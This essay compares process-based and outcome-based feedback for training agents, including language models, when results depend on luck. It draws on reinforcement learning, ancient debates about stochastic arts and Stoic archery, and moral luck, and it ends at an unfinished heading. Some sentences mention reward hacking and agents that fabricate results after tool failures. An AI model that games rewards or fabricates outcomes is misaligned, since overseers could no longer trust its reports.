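# Process-based and outcome-based feedback when results depend on chance

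## Two kinds of feedback, and results an agent does not fully control

Outcome feedback and process feedback are two ways to train or grade an agent. Outcome feedback depends only on the result, such as whether a patient recovered or a trade made money. Process feedback depends on the steps or decisions themselves, regardless of the result. Schools and hospitals use both. In machine learning, the difference has become a practical design question because engineers now train language models (neural networks that write text and, increasingly, operate software) by rewarding some of what they do, and must decide what to reward.

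The choice between process-based and outcome-based feedback matters much more when events outside the learner's control affect the result than when good work reliably brings good results. An investor can reason carefully and lose money, just as the archer of ancient philosophy can aim well and miss. Outcome-based feedback therefore sometimes fails to reward careful reasoning. Process-based feedback requires someone to judge the reasoning, and they may mistake reasoning that only sounds good for good reasoning.

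### Agents, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning from trial, error and reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, defines the basic terms. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new situation. For a language model that uses tools, the situation is all the text so far, including the tools' output. An action is the next fragment of text or, more coarsely, the next tool call. A rollout is one complete run of the task, from start to result. The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

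Training is meant to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.85, although no single run ever earns that amount. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) writes the expected reward of a policy π as J(π) = E[r(τ)], where τ is a rollout that the policy produces and r(τ) is the total reward along it. Because this definition already accounts for chance, luck would not be a problem for a learner that could observe J(π) directly, but real learners see only individual rollouts and have to estimate J(π) from them.

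The popular algorithms for training language models this way are policy-gradient methods. The agent attempts a task, and training then adjusts the network slightly to make the actions it took more probable if the reward was above some baseline, and less probable if it was below. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this favours actions whose expected reward is above average. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected reward and that average, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected reward when the policy picks the action.

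The learner doesn't know Q and V, so it has to estimate them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by running the same task many times, subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) describes a hard problem on which 31 attempts fail and one succeeds, so training strongly reinforces the reasoning in the successful attempt. This makes sense for a mathematics problem, because the successful attempt probably contains the idea the others lacked. But if all 32 attempts were equally good and one succeeded by luck, training would reinforce the lucky one just as strongly.

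Another problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions contributed to a result. A model may write thousands of words before it receives a single reward, and GRPO in its usual form applies the same advantage estimate to every word.

In their chapter, Sutton and Barto nonetheless recommend rewarding results. They argue that the reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. That would be reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The advice suits chess because the game has no dice or other random events, so a win is fair evidence of good play. A profitable trade is much weaker evidence of a trader's skill because it may be due to luck.

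### What "process" can mean

Later work mostly follows the definitions that Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, and process-based approaches supervise each step of the reasoning, including the last. A footnote extends the distinction to any sequence of actions.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, describes process-based and outcome-based feedback as ends of a spectrum. Its example is an automated business adviser. At the outcome end, engineers train the adviser on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, so it learns to favour actions that look good in hindsight. At the process end, the adviser imitates actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help evaluate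 them, judges to be good in advance. In between, the adviser might use predicted long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good beforehand.

Jia and colleagues define the terms more narrowly. Process supervision means a reward at every step, and outcome supervision means only the total reward at the end. These definitions differ in how often the reward arrives, but frequent feedback can still be about results. For example, a trader who checks the day's profit every evening gets frequent feedback that is always affected by luck.

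Timing aside, people who talk about rewarding process may mean rewarding an agent for getting each step right, for making a good decision given what it knew, or for putting in effort.

Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to check the steps of a solution for correctness and mark the first one with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. A solution with bad steps can still reach the right answer. In one problem from the study, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still doubled the six to get the correct total of 12 for two days.

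Decision quality is how good an action was given what the agent could know when it acted. Formally, it is the expected result of that action in that situation. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe a man of 55 whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead with it. The quality of that decision depends on the 8% risk of death, the five extra years of life expectancy and the pain relief, not on whether this man survived. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They use the term outcome bias for the failure to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome.

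Effort is what the agent itself contributes: its care, its work and, in principle, how well it chooses its means. The easiest part to count is the amount of work, and by that measure an agent that calls a dead tool ten times in a row has made a lot of effort. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to cope with faulty tools, treats such repetition as a defect. A run with four or more identical calls receives no reward, even if the agent completes the task.

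### Two tools, four cases

For example, an agent must look up one figure and may make only one call, to either of two tools. The agent can read a long log of earlier calls, in which the better tool succeeded 85% of the time and the worse tool 60%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Even here, an agent can do well in one of the three senses of process and badly in another. It can call the worse tool without making an error, so that every step is correct but the decision is poor. It can also study the log for an hour and still pick the worse tool, or glance at two numbers and pick the better one.

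Suppose an untrained policy picks each tool half the time. Its average reward is 0.725, so the better tool has an advantage of +0.125 and the worse tool −0.125. Over 200 runs the expected counts are these:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice (better tool) | 85 | 15 |
| Bad choice (worse tool) | 60 | 40 |

Of the 55 failures, 15 (about 27%) follow the good choice. Of the 145 successes, 60 (about 41%) follow the bad choice. The result is therefore misleading about the decision in 75 of the 200 runs. The good choice still succeeds more often, in 85 of its 100 runs against 60 of 100 for the bad choice. How many runs a learner needs to detect this difference depends on the variance of the results.

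These shares depend on the policy, and as it improves, bad luck accounts for a larger share of the failures that outcome feedback punishes. If the agent learns to pick the better tool nine times in ten, it fails in 175 of 1,000 runs, and 135 of those failures, or 77%, follow the good choice.

Everyday decisions fall into the same four categories. *Defining Decision Quality*, a teaching page on decision-making, gives the example of applying for a job one really wants and not getting it. Applying was still a good decision, and the sensible response to a similar opening is to apply again. A driver who runs a red light and arrives early has made a bad decision with a good outcome.

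Results can still be useful evidence. An observer who sees a failure but not which tool the agent used should put the probability of the worse tool at 73%, up from 50%. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and that results over a series of similar decisions can correct mistaken beliefs about the odds. The 85% and 60% success rates in the log came from earlier results. Without the log, an agent would have had no reason to prefer either tool, so picking the worse one would not have been a mistake. But an observer who knows both the odds and the choice learns nothing more about the quality of that choice from its result.

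### Where sound work can fail

In a mathematics problem with one right answer, a sound derivation always leads to that answer. A flawed one rarely does, though the face-mask example is an exception. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong steps usually lead to a wrong final answer. Much of the success of reinforcement learning with language models has come in mathematics and programming, where proofs and tests can establish whether an answer is correct. Bereket and Leskovec contrast these deterministic domains with scientific experiments, where an answer can be checkable and still vary by chance.

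A correct forecast can score worse than an incorrect one. Levy asks for the probability that a fair die will land on six, and the right forecast is 1/6. If forecasts are scored by squared error, 0 is perfect and lower scores are better. On the five rolls out of six when the die lands on another number, the right forecast scores 0.028 and an overconfident forecast of "impossible" scores 0. When the die lands on six, the right forecast scores 0.69 and "impossible" scores 1. The right forecast has the better average over many rolls, 0.139 compared with 0.167, but on any single roll a more extreme forecast would have scored better.

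In trading, the noise is larger. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick stocks, using the return over the next ten days in excess of a market index as the market reward. Anyone can verify this return, but they point out that a positive one may come from luck rather than sound analysis. They model the return as the value that the reasoning justifies plus a random term. A reward can therefore be easy to check without being informative about the decision, although in mathematics it is both.

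Medicine has faced this problem for longer. If surgeons operate without mistakes on a hundred patients like the man with the heart condition, about eight will still die. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* argues that outcome measures are most useful for broad comparisons, and that they become less indicative, and process measures relatively more useful, as the focus narrows to a hospital, a specialty or a single doctor. *Developing 'robust performance benchmarks' for the next Australian Health Care Agreement* adds that process measures are fairer because they cover what is clearly the clinician's own responsibility.

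Software agents face chance when their tools time out, refuse access or return stale data. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, first with reliable tools and then with tools that gave a clean response to only about 60% of calls. In 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, the model did worse with the faulty tools, in one case by 46.7 percentage points. Not all of this decline was due to luck, because an agent can do something about a faulty tool.

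### The boundary of control

Luck is the part of a result due to events the agent neither chose nor could foresee. How much of a result counts as luck depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. Sutton and Barto's chapter puts it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, which is narrower than the limit of its knowledge, and adds that designers may draw it in different places for different purposes. In one exercise, a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line can also move during learning, as the agent's control and understanding grow.

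Retrying is the simplest case. Suppose the two-tool agent can make more than one call, and every failure is a temporary fault that clears on half of all retries. One retry raises the better tool's success rate from 85% to 92.5% and the worse tool's from 60% to 80%. A second retry raises the worse tool's rate to 90%, so an agent that is willing to retry the worse tool twice succeeds more often than one that tries the better tool once and gives up. The agent could also switch tools after a failure. If the tools fail independently and the agent notices the failure, it succeeds 94% of the time whichever tool it tries first. The agent's skill is then in noticing and responding to failures, and its first choice of tool, which set its chance of success when it had only one call, affects only how many calls it needs.

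Real agents differ widely in that skill. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of fault into 30 multi-step tasks and tested four agents over 2,100 runs. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries. The other six kinds never cleared, but every task had another route to the answer. The weakest agent reached the correct result in 18.9% of its runs and the strongest in 67.6%. Some of that gap may be general ability at the tasks, but very little of it can be luck, because each agent faced the same faults over 525 runs. Recovery also varied by fault, with the agents getting past the three temporary faults in 55% to 60% of runs but past a denied permission in only 6.6%.

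An agent that sees an error message often cannot tell whether the fault is temporary. Blind retrying looks like skill if the fault passes, and Chen and colleagues observe that a reasonable attempt at recovery may still earn a low reward if it persists. They therefore decide in advance which response each episode calls for. In some episodes the original tool remains usable and retrying can work, in others the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest nothing will work and the agent should stop and refer the problem to someone else. They trained agents on all three kinds but scored them only on solvable episodes, because the existing benchmarks give no credit for stopping, even when it is the right decision.

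Retrying can also do harm. A tool may carry out an action and then return an error, so an agent that simply tries again might make a payment twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action has already taken effect before repeating it. Sometimes the agent does not decide whether to retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, supplies software that developers can place between an agent and its tools to retry failed calls. With this software in place, the agent may never see a passing timeout that would otherwise test how it responds.

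## Goals defined as doing everything one can: the archer and the ancient arts of aiming

Greek and Roman philosophers also asked how much of a result to attribute to the person who acts. They asked this about crafts, because a doctor can treat a patient correctly and the patient can still die. In the second century BC they were also debating the same question about life as a whole. Antipater of Tarsus, head of the Stoic school in Athens, defined life's goal as doing everything one can to get certain things, whether or not one gets them. His critics thought the definition incoherent, and scholars still disagree about what kind of skill the Stoics had in mind.

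### Arts that aim

The word "stochastic" now describes processes that involve chance, but its Greek root is about aiming. Di Piazza (2016), in *The Uncertainty of Medicine*, derives the verb *stochazesthai* from a noun for a target. The verb first meant to aim at a target, then to aim at doing something, then to try with no guarantee of success. Someone who tries this way has to guess what will work, so the verb also came to mean to conjecture, and sometimes merely to approximate. Greenbaum (2010), in *Arrows, Aiming and Divination*, notes that a related noun came to mean "diviner".

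A stochastic art (*technē stochastikē*) is a skill whose practitioner can aim at a result but cannot ensure it. A Greek introduction to medicine that circulated among the works of the physician Galen contrasts carpenters, shipbuilders and architects, who always achieve their goal, with doctors, public speakers, ships' pilots and archers, who achieve theirs only most of the time. A collapsed table shows that the carpenter broke the rules of carpentry, but a patient's death does not show that the doctor broke the rules of medicine.

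Doctors needed this distinction to defend their profession. *L'usage de la conjecture technique chez Galien de Pergame* (Hébrard, 2019) explains that a practitioner who cannot account for failures after correct treatment looks incompetent to lay people, who may then attribute the successes to luck too. *On the Art*, a medical treatise traditionally attributed to Hippocrates, defends medicine against critics who credited its successes to luck. They also argued that some patients recover without a doctor and others die despite having one.

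Ancient writers disagreed about what causes the failures. Plato, in the *Philebus*, contrasts carpentry, which works by exact measurement, with medicine and navigation, which rely on guesswork. On Hébrard's reading, another Hippocratic treatise, *On Ancient Medicine*, traces a doctor's errors to incomplete knowledge. On this account, a doctor who knew everything about a patient's body would always succeed, but no human being could know that much. Aristotle thought that some failures would remain even then. He held that honey-water helps people with fever for the most part, and that there can be no science of the exceptions.

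*On Ancient Medicine* also compares bad doctors to bad ship's pilots, whose mistakes don't show in calm weather. Most patients with mild illnesses recover even when treated badly, so a doctor's incompetence becomes obvious only in a dangerous disease, as a pilot's does only in a storm. Results are therefore evidence about skill, but mostly in hard cases.

### The doctor's job

Aristotle defended practitioners in two short passages. In the *Topics*, he says that no speaker will use every method to persuade and no doctor will use every method to heal, but if "he omits none of the available means" his grasp of the science is adequate. This standard is lower than literally doing everything, because it covers only the available means and the practitioner has to choose among them.

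In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that the function of rhetoric is to find the available means of persuasion in each case, more than to persuade. Likewise, the function of medicine is to promote health "as far as possible" rather than to restore it, since a doctor can properly treat even a patient who cannot recover. Aristotle is separating an art's function (*ergon*) from its end (*telos*). The end of medicine is still health, but a doctor whose patient dies despite proper treatment has performed the function without reaching the end.

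Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, turned these remarks into a systematic contrast. Greenbaum reproduces a summary of it by the historian of philosophy Katerina Ierodiakonou, which comes to this:

| | Stochastic art, such as medicine | Productive art, such as building or weaving |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Systematic, but not fully fixed | Fixed |
| Function | To aim at doing everything possible to reach the end | To reach the end |
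| Success | Does not depend on the final outcome | Depends on the finished product |
| Failure | Comes from the nature of the art, because outside factors also affect what it works on | Comes only from faulty work |

Hébrard explains that function and end coincide in building, since a builder who does everything the art requires will get a house, but coincide only partly in medicine. This lets Alexander distinguish a competent doctor from a lucky one. A competent doctor whose patient dies has performed the function without achieving the end, while an ignorant healer whose patient recovers has achieved the end by accident.

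This defence is limited because someone can follow an art fully and still do badly if the art itself is mistaken. One of Alexander's own examples illustrates this. A doctor reasons that most patients with a certain kind of illness have overeaten, that bloodletting usually cures people who have overeaten, and that it may therefore cure this patient. By the standard of the *Topics*, he has a fully adequate grasp of medicine, since he has omitted none of his art's methods. But for most illnesses, bloodletting does no good and can do harm.

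Greenbaum defends astrology in the same way, arguing that it is a stochastic art like medicine and that an astrologer who does everything in her power to predict correctly has not failed if the prediction is wrong. She grants that an astrologer's competence matters, but if wrong predictions never counted against the art, no number of them could discredit it. Alexander wanted to avoid that conclusion about medicine. Hébrard calls it absurd to hold that repeated failures give no reason to doubt that medicine is a real skill. The ancient definition does not have this consequence, because it requires a stochastic art to achieve its goal for the most part. A good overall record entitles a doctor to an excuse when one patient dies. And since some patients recover without treatment, as the critics in *On the Art* pointed out, treated patients have to recover more often than untreated ones.

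### Antipater's formula and Cicero's archer

Like other Greek schools, the Stoics held that each person has one final goal, happiness (*eudaimonia*), and that a rational person does everything else for its sake. Aristotle, as later Greeks usually understood him, thought that happiness requires virtue together with some minimum of health, wealth and good fortune. The Stoics thought that virtue is enough, and they called health and wealth "indifferents", meaning that having them makes no difference to how happy a person is. They still held that a virtuous person looks after her health and property whenever circumstances allow. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein, 2014) explains that, on this view, a person can be happy without good health but must still cultivate it, because neglecting it would ordinarily be a failure of virtue.

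Successive Stoics tried to fit both claims into one definition of the goal. *The Final End*, a set of University of Vermont course notes, collects their attempts. Zeno, the school's founder, defined the goal as living in agreement, which his successors expanded to living in agreement with nature. Diogenes of Babylon, Antipater's teacher, defined it as reasoning well when selecting things that accord with nature, such as health, and rejecting their opposites. Antipater also offered a new definition: doing everything in one's power, constantly and unswervingly, to obtain what nature promotes.

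Epictetus, a Stoic who taught some two and a half centuries later, describes such a life by imagining a sea voyage. The traveller can choose the captain, the crew, the day and the moment to sail. When a storm comes, he has done his part, and the rest is someone else's business. If the ship sinks, all he can still do is drown without screaming or blaming God.

Cicero gives the best-known illustration in *De Finibus* (*On Ends*), a dialogue of 45 BC. A man sets out to shoot an arrow or throw a spear at a mark. He must do everything he can to aim straight, and doing so is his ultimate end, which corresponds to what the Stoics call the highest good in life. Hitting the mark is "to be selected but not sought", in the translation that Sellars quotes in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*.

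Scholars usually explain the passage with two Greek words, *skopos* for the target and *telos* for the goal. In the case of health, the target is being healthy, and the goal is doing everything one can to be healthy. Things outside a person's control can make her miss the target but not the goal. The Greeks did not always use the words this way. Greenbaum quotes a summary of Stoic ethics by Arius Didymus in which the *skopos* is the shield that archers shoot at and the *telos* is hitting it. In that usage, an archer misses the *telos* too if the wind blows the arrow aside.

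### Two ancient objections

Ancient critics made two main complaints about the formula. According to one, it gives life two goals. Plutarch, a Greek philosopher and biographer writing around AD 100, states the problem in a work against the Stoics, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Life has one final goal, and a rational person refers every action to it.
2. That goal is doing everything one can to obtain things such as health.
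3. Someone who does everything she can to obtain health is acting for the sake of obtaining health.
4. So either obtaining health is a second final goal, or people should refer their actions to something other than their final goal.

Both options in the fourth step contradict the first premise, and Plutarch thinks the second option is even further from common sense.

Carneades, a sceptic in Plato's Academy and a contemporary of Antipater, had already pressed the Stoics on this point. He argued that no skill is concerned only with itself. Medicine is the skill of health and navigation the skill of steering a ship, so wisdom, the skill of living, must also have an object outside itself. Klein reconstructs the dilemma the Stoics face if virtue aims at results that are valuable in their own right. If they count those results as part of happiness, virtue alone is no longer enough for happiness.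 If they leave them out, rational action has two separate ends.

The other complaint is that it makes no sense to work hard for something that has no value. Tad Brennan, a scholar of Stoicism whose account the Vermont notes follow, presents it as three claims that do not seem to fit together:

1. An action is rational only to the extent that it is related to the final goal.
2. Only virtue is good, and it alone is the final goal.
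3. It is rational to pursue things other than virtue, such as food and health.

Aristo, a pupil of Zeno, gave up the third claim, holding that if indifferents have no value, there is no reason to prefer one to another. Chrysippus, a later head of the school, replied that this would leave virtue without a function, since its function is to choose wisely among indifferents. Aristotle's followers could give up the second claim because they counted health as a good, but the Stoics wanted to keep all three.

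Plutarch thought that nobody could sensibly make doing everything they can their ultimate goal. An archer who said that he does everything in his power for the sake of doing everything in his power, and not to hit the target, would be talking in riddles. It would be like saying that health exists for the sake of medicines. The Stoics could answer that the value lies in the good reasoning used in the pursuit. Plutarch replies that reasoning cannot be good if its only purpose is to get something unimportant. The Vermont notes compare someone who reasons this way to an obsessive collector of rubber bands, and suggest that it would be even worse if she also said she didn't care whether she got any.

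### Replies from Striker, Inwood and Irwin

Modern defenders of the Stoics mostly start from the difference between target and goal. Gisela Striker, in *Antipater, or the Art of Living* (1986), takes the comparison to mean that the archer cares about shooting well and not about whether the arrow hits. On this reading health is a target but not a goal, which answers the charge that the formula has two goals. Brad Inwood's *Goal and Target in Stoicism* (1986) explains how the words acquired this meaning. The *skopos* (target) had been happiness considered as an object, and the *telos* (goal) had been attaining it. Antipater changed the contrast so that an agent could miss the target and still achieve the goal. According to Klein, Inwood sees that this fits awkwardly with the usual idea of a stochastic art but still holds that the Stoics thought of virtue as one.

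Terence Irwin goes further and rejects the argument's premise that everything a person rationally cares about must be part of her happiness. He argues that the Stoics have no reason to accept it once they have distinguished ends from objectives. A Stoic can then care about her health, and even be disappointed when she loses it, without treating it as part of her final goal.

These replies deal better with the question of how many goals there are than with Plutarch's complaint about value. Ordinary archers have reason to care about shooting skilfully because skilful shots hit more often and hits are worth having. If a hit is worth nothing, the distinction between target and goal does not by itself explain why anyone should aim at that target, or why one way of shooting counts as better than another.

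### Why Klein thinks the comparison is wrong

Klein argues that the problem comes from comparing virtue to a stochastic art at all. He accepts that they are alike in that an observer cannot infer bad practice from a bad result in either case. But Aristotle would say the same about virtue, so this likeness is not distinctively Stoic. Klein finds two differences that matter more.

One difference between these arts and Stoic virtue is where their value comes from. People learn archery because hitting targets is valuable, and that value justifies the practice. Individual archers may sometimes shoot just to show their skill, but if hitting a target had never fed or protected anyone, archery would lack its original purpose. Medicine depends in the same way on the value of health, and navigation on the value of bringing ships safely to port. Stoic virtue doesn't depend on the value of its results.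 According to the Stoics, looking after one's health well is good entirely because of the activity itself, not because health is good.

Aristotle and the Stoics also differ on what the agent should want. Aristotle's doctor cannot decide to cure a patient, since that is not up to her, but she can rationally wish for it. A fully rational Stoic doctor does everything she can to cure the patient, because her art requires it. She does not desire the cure itself, since that would mean holding a false belief about what is good. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, adds that someone who has acted well has nothing to regret, whatever happens afterwards.

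Shortly after the archer example, Cicero's Stoic speaker says that wisdom is like acting or dancing, where the end is the performance itself, and unlike navigation or medicine. Epictetus compares virtue to playing ball. Good players throw and catch the ball with great care, though nobody in the game cares whether it is a good thing to have. Epictetus says that the ball at Socrates' trial was his life, exile, poison and the fate of his children, and that Socrates played it well. Klein adds that this resembles an idea that the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes as modern. In golf, getting the ball into the hole is a trivial result, and the value of playing lies in how the golfer goes about it.

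The comparison with games also partly answers Plutarch's objection, since it shows that people can have good reasons to pursue something they consider worthless in itself. Brennan thinks it shows no more than that. Games usually have some value beyond themselves, such as entertainment or practice for other activities, but a life has no obvious value of that kind. The Stoics therefore needed further reasons for playing this particular game. The Vermont notes suggest a few, including that human nature is made for it and that virtue needs some material to work on.

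Many scholars have thought that the Stoics compared virtue to archery. Sellars, for example, credits the comparison to Antipater. Klein, however, thinks that it probably began with Carneades, who wanted to force the Stoics into Aristotle's position, and that Cicero's passage preserves a Stoic reply to him. On this reading, the passage contrasts ordinary archers, who want to hit the target, with a Stoic archer, whose goal would be only to aim well.

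The evidence for this history is indirect. Carneades wrote nothing, and Cicero's report of his argument mentions medicine and navigation but not archery. The Latin of the archer passage may be corrupt, and editors disagree about which words belong in it. But Antipater's formula does not mention an archer either, and the remark about acting and dancing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Stoics considered virtue a stochastic art. Klein's point about value does not depend on who first thought of the archer.

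If the value of a skill comes from its results, a long run of failures is a reason for a practitioner to change her methods or give up the skill, even though she may be blameless for each failure because she did everything she could. If all the value is in the performance, the failures are a reason to change only if they show that she was performing badly.

### Moral luck

Aristotle and the Stoics were closer on praise and blame. Klein notes that Aristotle also thought people deserve praise and blame only for what is within their control, and that he based both on a person's decision rather than on how things turned out. Philosophers now call a version of this idea the control principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not morally assess two people differently if the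 only differences between them are due to luck.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams questioned the control principle in a pair of papers, both titled *Moral Luck* (1976). The standard example, which grew out of one of Nagel's, involves two equally drunk and reckless drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One hits nobody, and the other kills a child who happened to be standing there. Most people blame the second driver more, although neither had any control over where the child was. If the drivers differ only by luck, the control principle and this judgment cannot both be right.

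Nagel thought the problem went well beyond results. Luck also affects the situations people face. Someone who became a concentration camp officer in Nazi Germany might have led a quiet and harmless life had he emigrated to Argentina before the Nazis came to power. Luck affects people's temperament and character too, and the earlier causes of their choices. Nagel argued that if moral judgment had to set all of this aside, almost nothing would be left to judge, and he did not think the problem had a solution.

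Williams was more interested in how people see their own actions. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of the driver if he recovered from it too easily. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. For Williams, whether that choice was justified depends on whether the painter succeeds, which he cannot know when he leaves. If he fails because he lacks the talent, he was wrong to go, but if an injury on the journey stops him from painting, his project has failed without showing that he was wrong.

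One common reply is that the result matters only as evidence. Norvin Richards argued in *Luck and Desert* (1986) that we rarely know exactly how reckless a driver was, and that a death can give us reason to suspect that the driver was more reckless. On this view, if we knew that the two drivers were equally reckless, we should blame them equally. This explains only some of the difference in how people judge such cases, since experiments on outcome bias find that results influence people's judgments even when they already know everything the decision-maker knew.

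Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. The driver who killed the child is responsible for a death as well as for reckless driving, and the other driver only for reckless driving. But neither is a worse person or more to blame overall. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), agrees that the drivers are equally at fault, but thinks that the one who killed should feel and accept more responsibility. If he felt no worse than the lucky driver, he would be treating the death as if it had nothing to do with him.

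The law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, and a driver who kills someone more severely than one who drove the same way and killed no one. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis asked whether this can be just. He imagined a court that makes everyone convicted of attempted murder draw lots and gives the losers the harsher sentence. He argued that the present system is in effect already such a lottery, because the sentence depends on whether the victim dies. On this view, people who are equally guilty face the same risk of punishment, even though the punishments they receive differ. Lewis was not sure that this made the practice just, but he did not think it was obviously unjust.

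Other philosophers give up the control principle. Michael Moore argues that anyone who refuses to count luck in results must, to be consistent, also refuse to count luck in circumstances and character. Since that would leave nobody responsible for anything, he concludes that results can count. Zimmerman agrees about what consistency requires but denies that results count. On his view, a sober driver who would have driven drunk if a friend had not hidden his keys can be as blameworthy as a man who did drive drunk, even though the sober driver did nothing and caused nothing for which he could be blamed.

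## When chance averages out of an outcome reward, and when it does not

David Lewis defended punishing people for results on the grounds that equally guilty people face the same lottery. A learner rewarded for results also faces a lottery, but it draws thousands of times, while a defendant draws once. Over many draws, good and bad luck tend to cancel. When they do, outcome feedback favours the same policy as a perfect judge of decisions would, but more slowly. Whether luck cancels depends on how engineers turn results into rewards and on which results the learner sees, and in several common situations it does not.

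### Why luck cancels in expectation

Suppose an agent in situation s takes action a and receives the reward

R = Q(s, a) + ε

where Q(s, a) is the quality of the decision and ε is luck. Because decision quality is an expected result, luck averages zero for every pair of s and a, or E[ε | s, a] = 0. A policy-gradient method changes the network by

g = ∇log π(a | s) × (R − b)

where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable and b is a baseline that does not depend on the action. Substituting for R gives the expected update:

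E[g] = E[∇log π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − b)] + E[∇log π(a | s) × ε]

For any given situation and action, the direction is fixed and ε averages to zero, so the last term vanishes. The remaining update is the one a perfect judge would produce by rewarding each action with Q(s, a).

In the earlier two-tool example, the tools succeed 85% and 60% of the time. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of picking the better tool. It starts at even odds, and the baseline is 0.725. A positive update makes the policy more likely to pick the better tool.

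| Run | Share of runs | Update from the result | Update from a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeds | 42.5% | +0.1375 | +0.0625 |
| Better tool fails | 7.5% | −0.3625 | +0.0625 |
| Worse tool succeeds | 30% | −0.1375 | +0.0625 |
| Worse tool fails | 20% | +0.3625 | +0.0625 |
| Average | | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

The result moves the policy the wrong way in 37.5% of runs, the same 75 in 200 where it was misleading about the decision. On average, it moves the policy exactly as far as the judge does. The judge's update is the same every time, but the update from the result has a standard deviation of 0.21, more than three times its mean.

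*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for tasks with many steps. If each step's reward carries independent noise that averages zero, the expected gradient is unchanged. The noise can add to the variance, but the upper limit on the added variance grows with the number of steps and is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. The paper also proves that averaging never removes a bias that changes which actions look best. If a scoring fault added 0.3 to the worse tool's reward every time, that tool would appear to earn 0.90 against the better tool's 0.85, and more runs would only strengthen the learner's preference for the worse tool.

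They then ask whether to spend a fixed budget on less noisy rewards or on more of them. If some noise, such as luck, remains however much is spent on each reward, then by their formula, it is better to buy as many of the cheapest rewards as possible. But the budget covers only the scoring. When each run is also expensive, as with a surgical operation or a product launch, judging the decision carefully may be the cheaper way to learn.

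### How many runs luck costs

A standard formula gives the number of runs that an experimenter needs with each tool to tell two success rates apart. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the normal approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With success rates of 85% and 60%, n is about 47 runs per tool, and with 52% and 50% it is about 9,800. A perfect judge would need to look at each tool only once. Halving the difference in success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs, because the formula divides by the square of that difference.

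The same arithmetic applies to a learner, even though it doesn't run significance tests. After 94 runs, 47 with each tool, the average update in the example is about 2.8 standard errors above zero. The comparison also slows down as the policy improves, because the policy tries the worse tool less often. If it picks the better tool nine times in ten, it takes 470 runs to try the worse one 47 times.

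These runs can be attempts at different tasks. *AlphaSchema* (2026) describes a system that searches for trading signals by drawing up plans, having a language model implement each one, and scoring it on past market data. A single plan's score is noisy, partly because the model may implement the plan well or badly. But the same components recur in many plans, so the system can estimate each component's value by pooling the scores of all the plans that contain it. The noise raises the variance of these estimates but doesn't change the quantity being estimated. Training a language model pools results more loosely, since training on one question changes how the model answers similar ones.

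Even without luck, learning from a single reward at the end can take many episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that learning from the total reward alone can be about as efficient as learning from a reward at every step, provided the problem has the right structure. But they construct a two-step task in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the reward function. If the learner sees the reward for each step, the number grows only with the square of the dimensions. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the total, and any luck in the outcome adds to it.

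### Scoring forecasts against what happened

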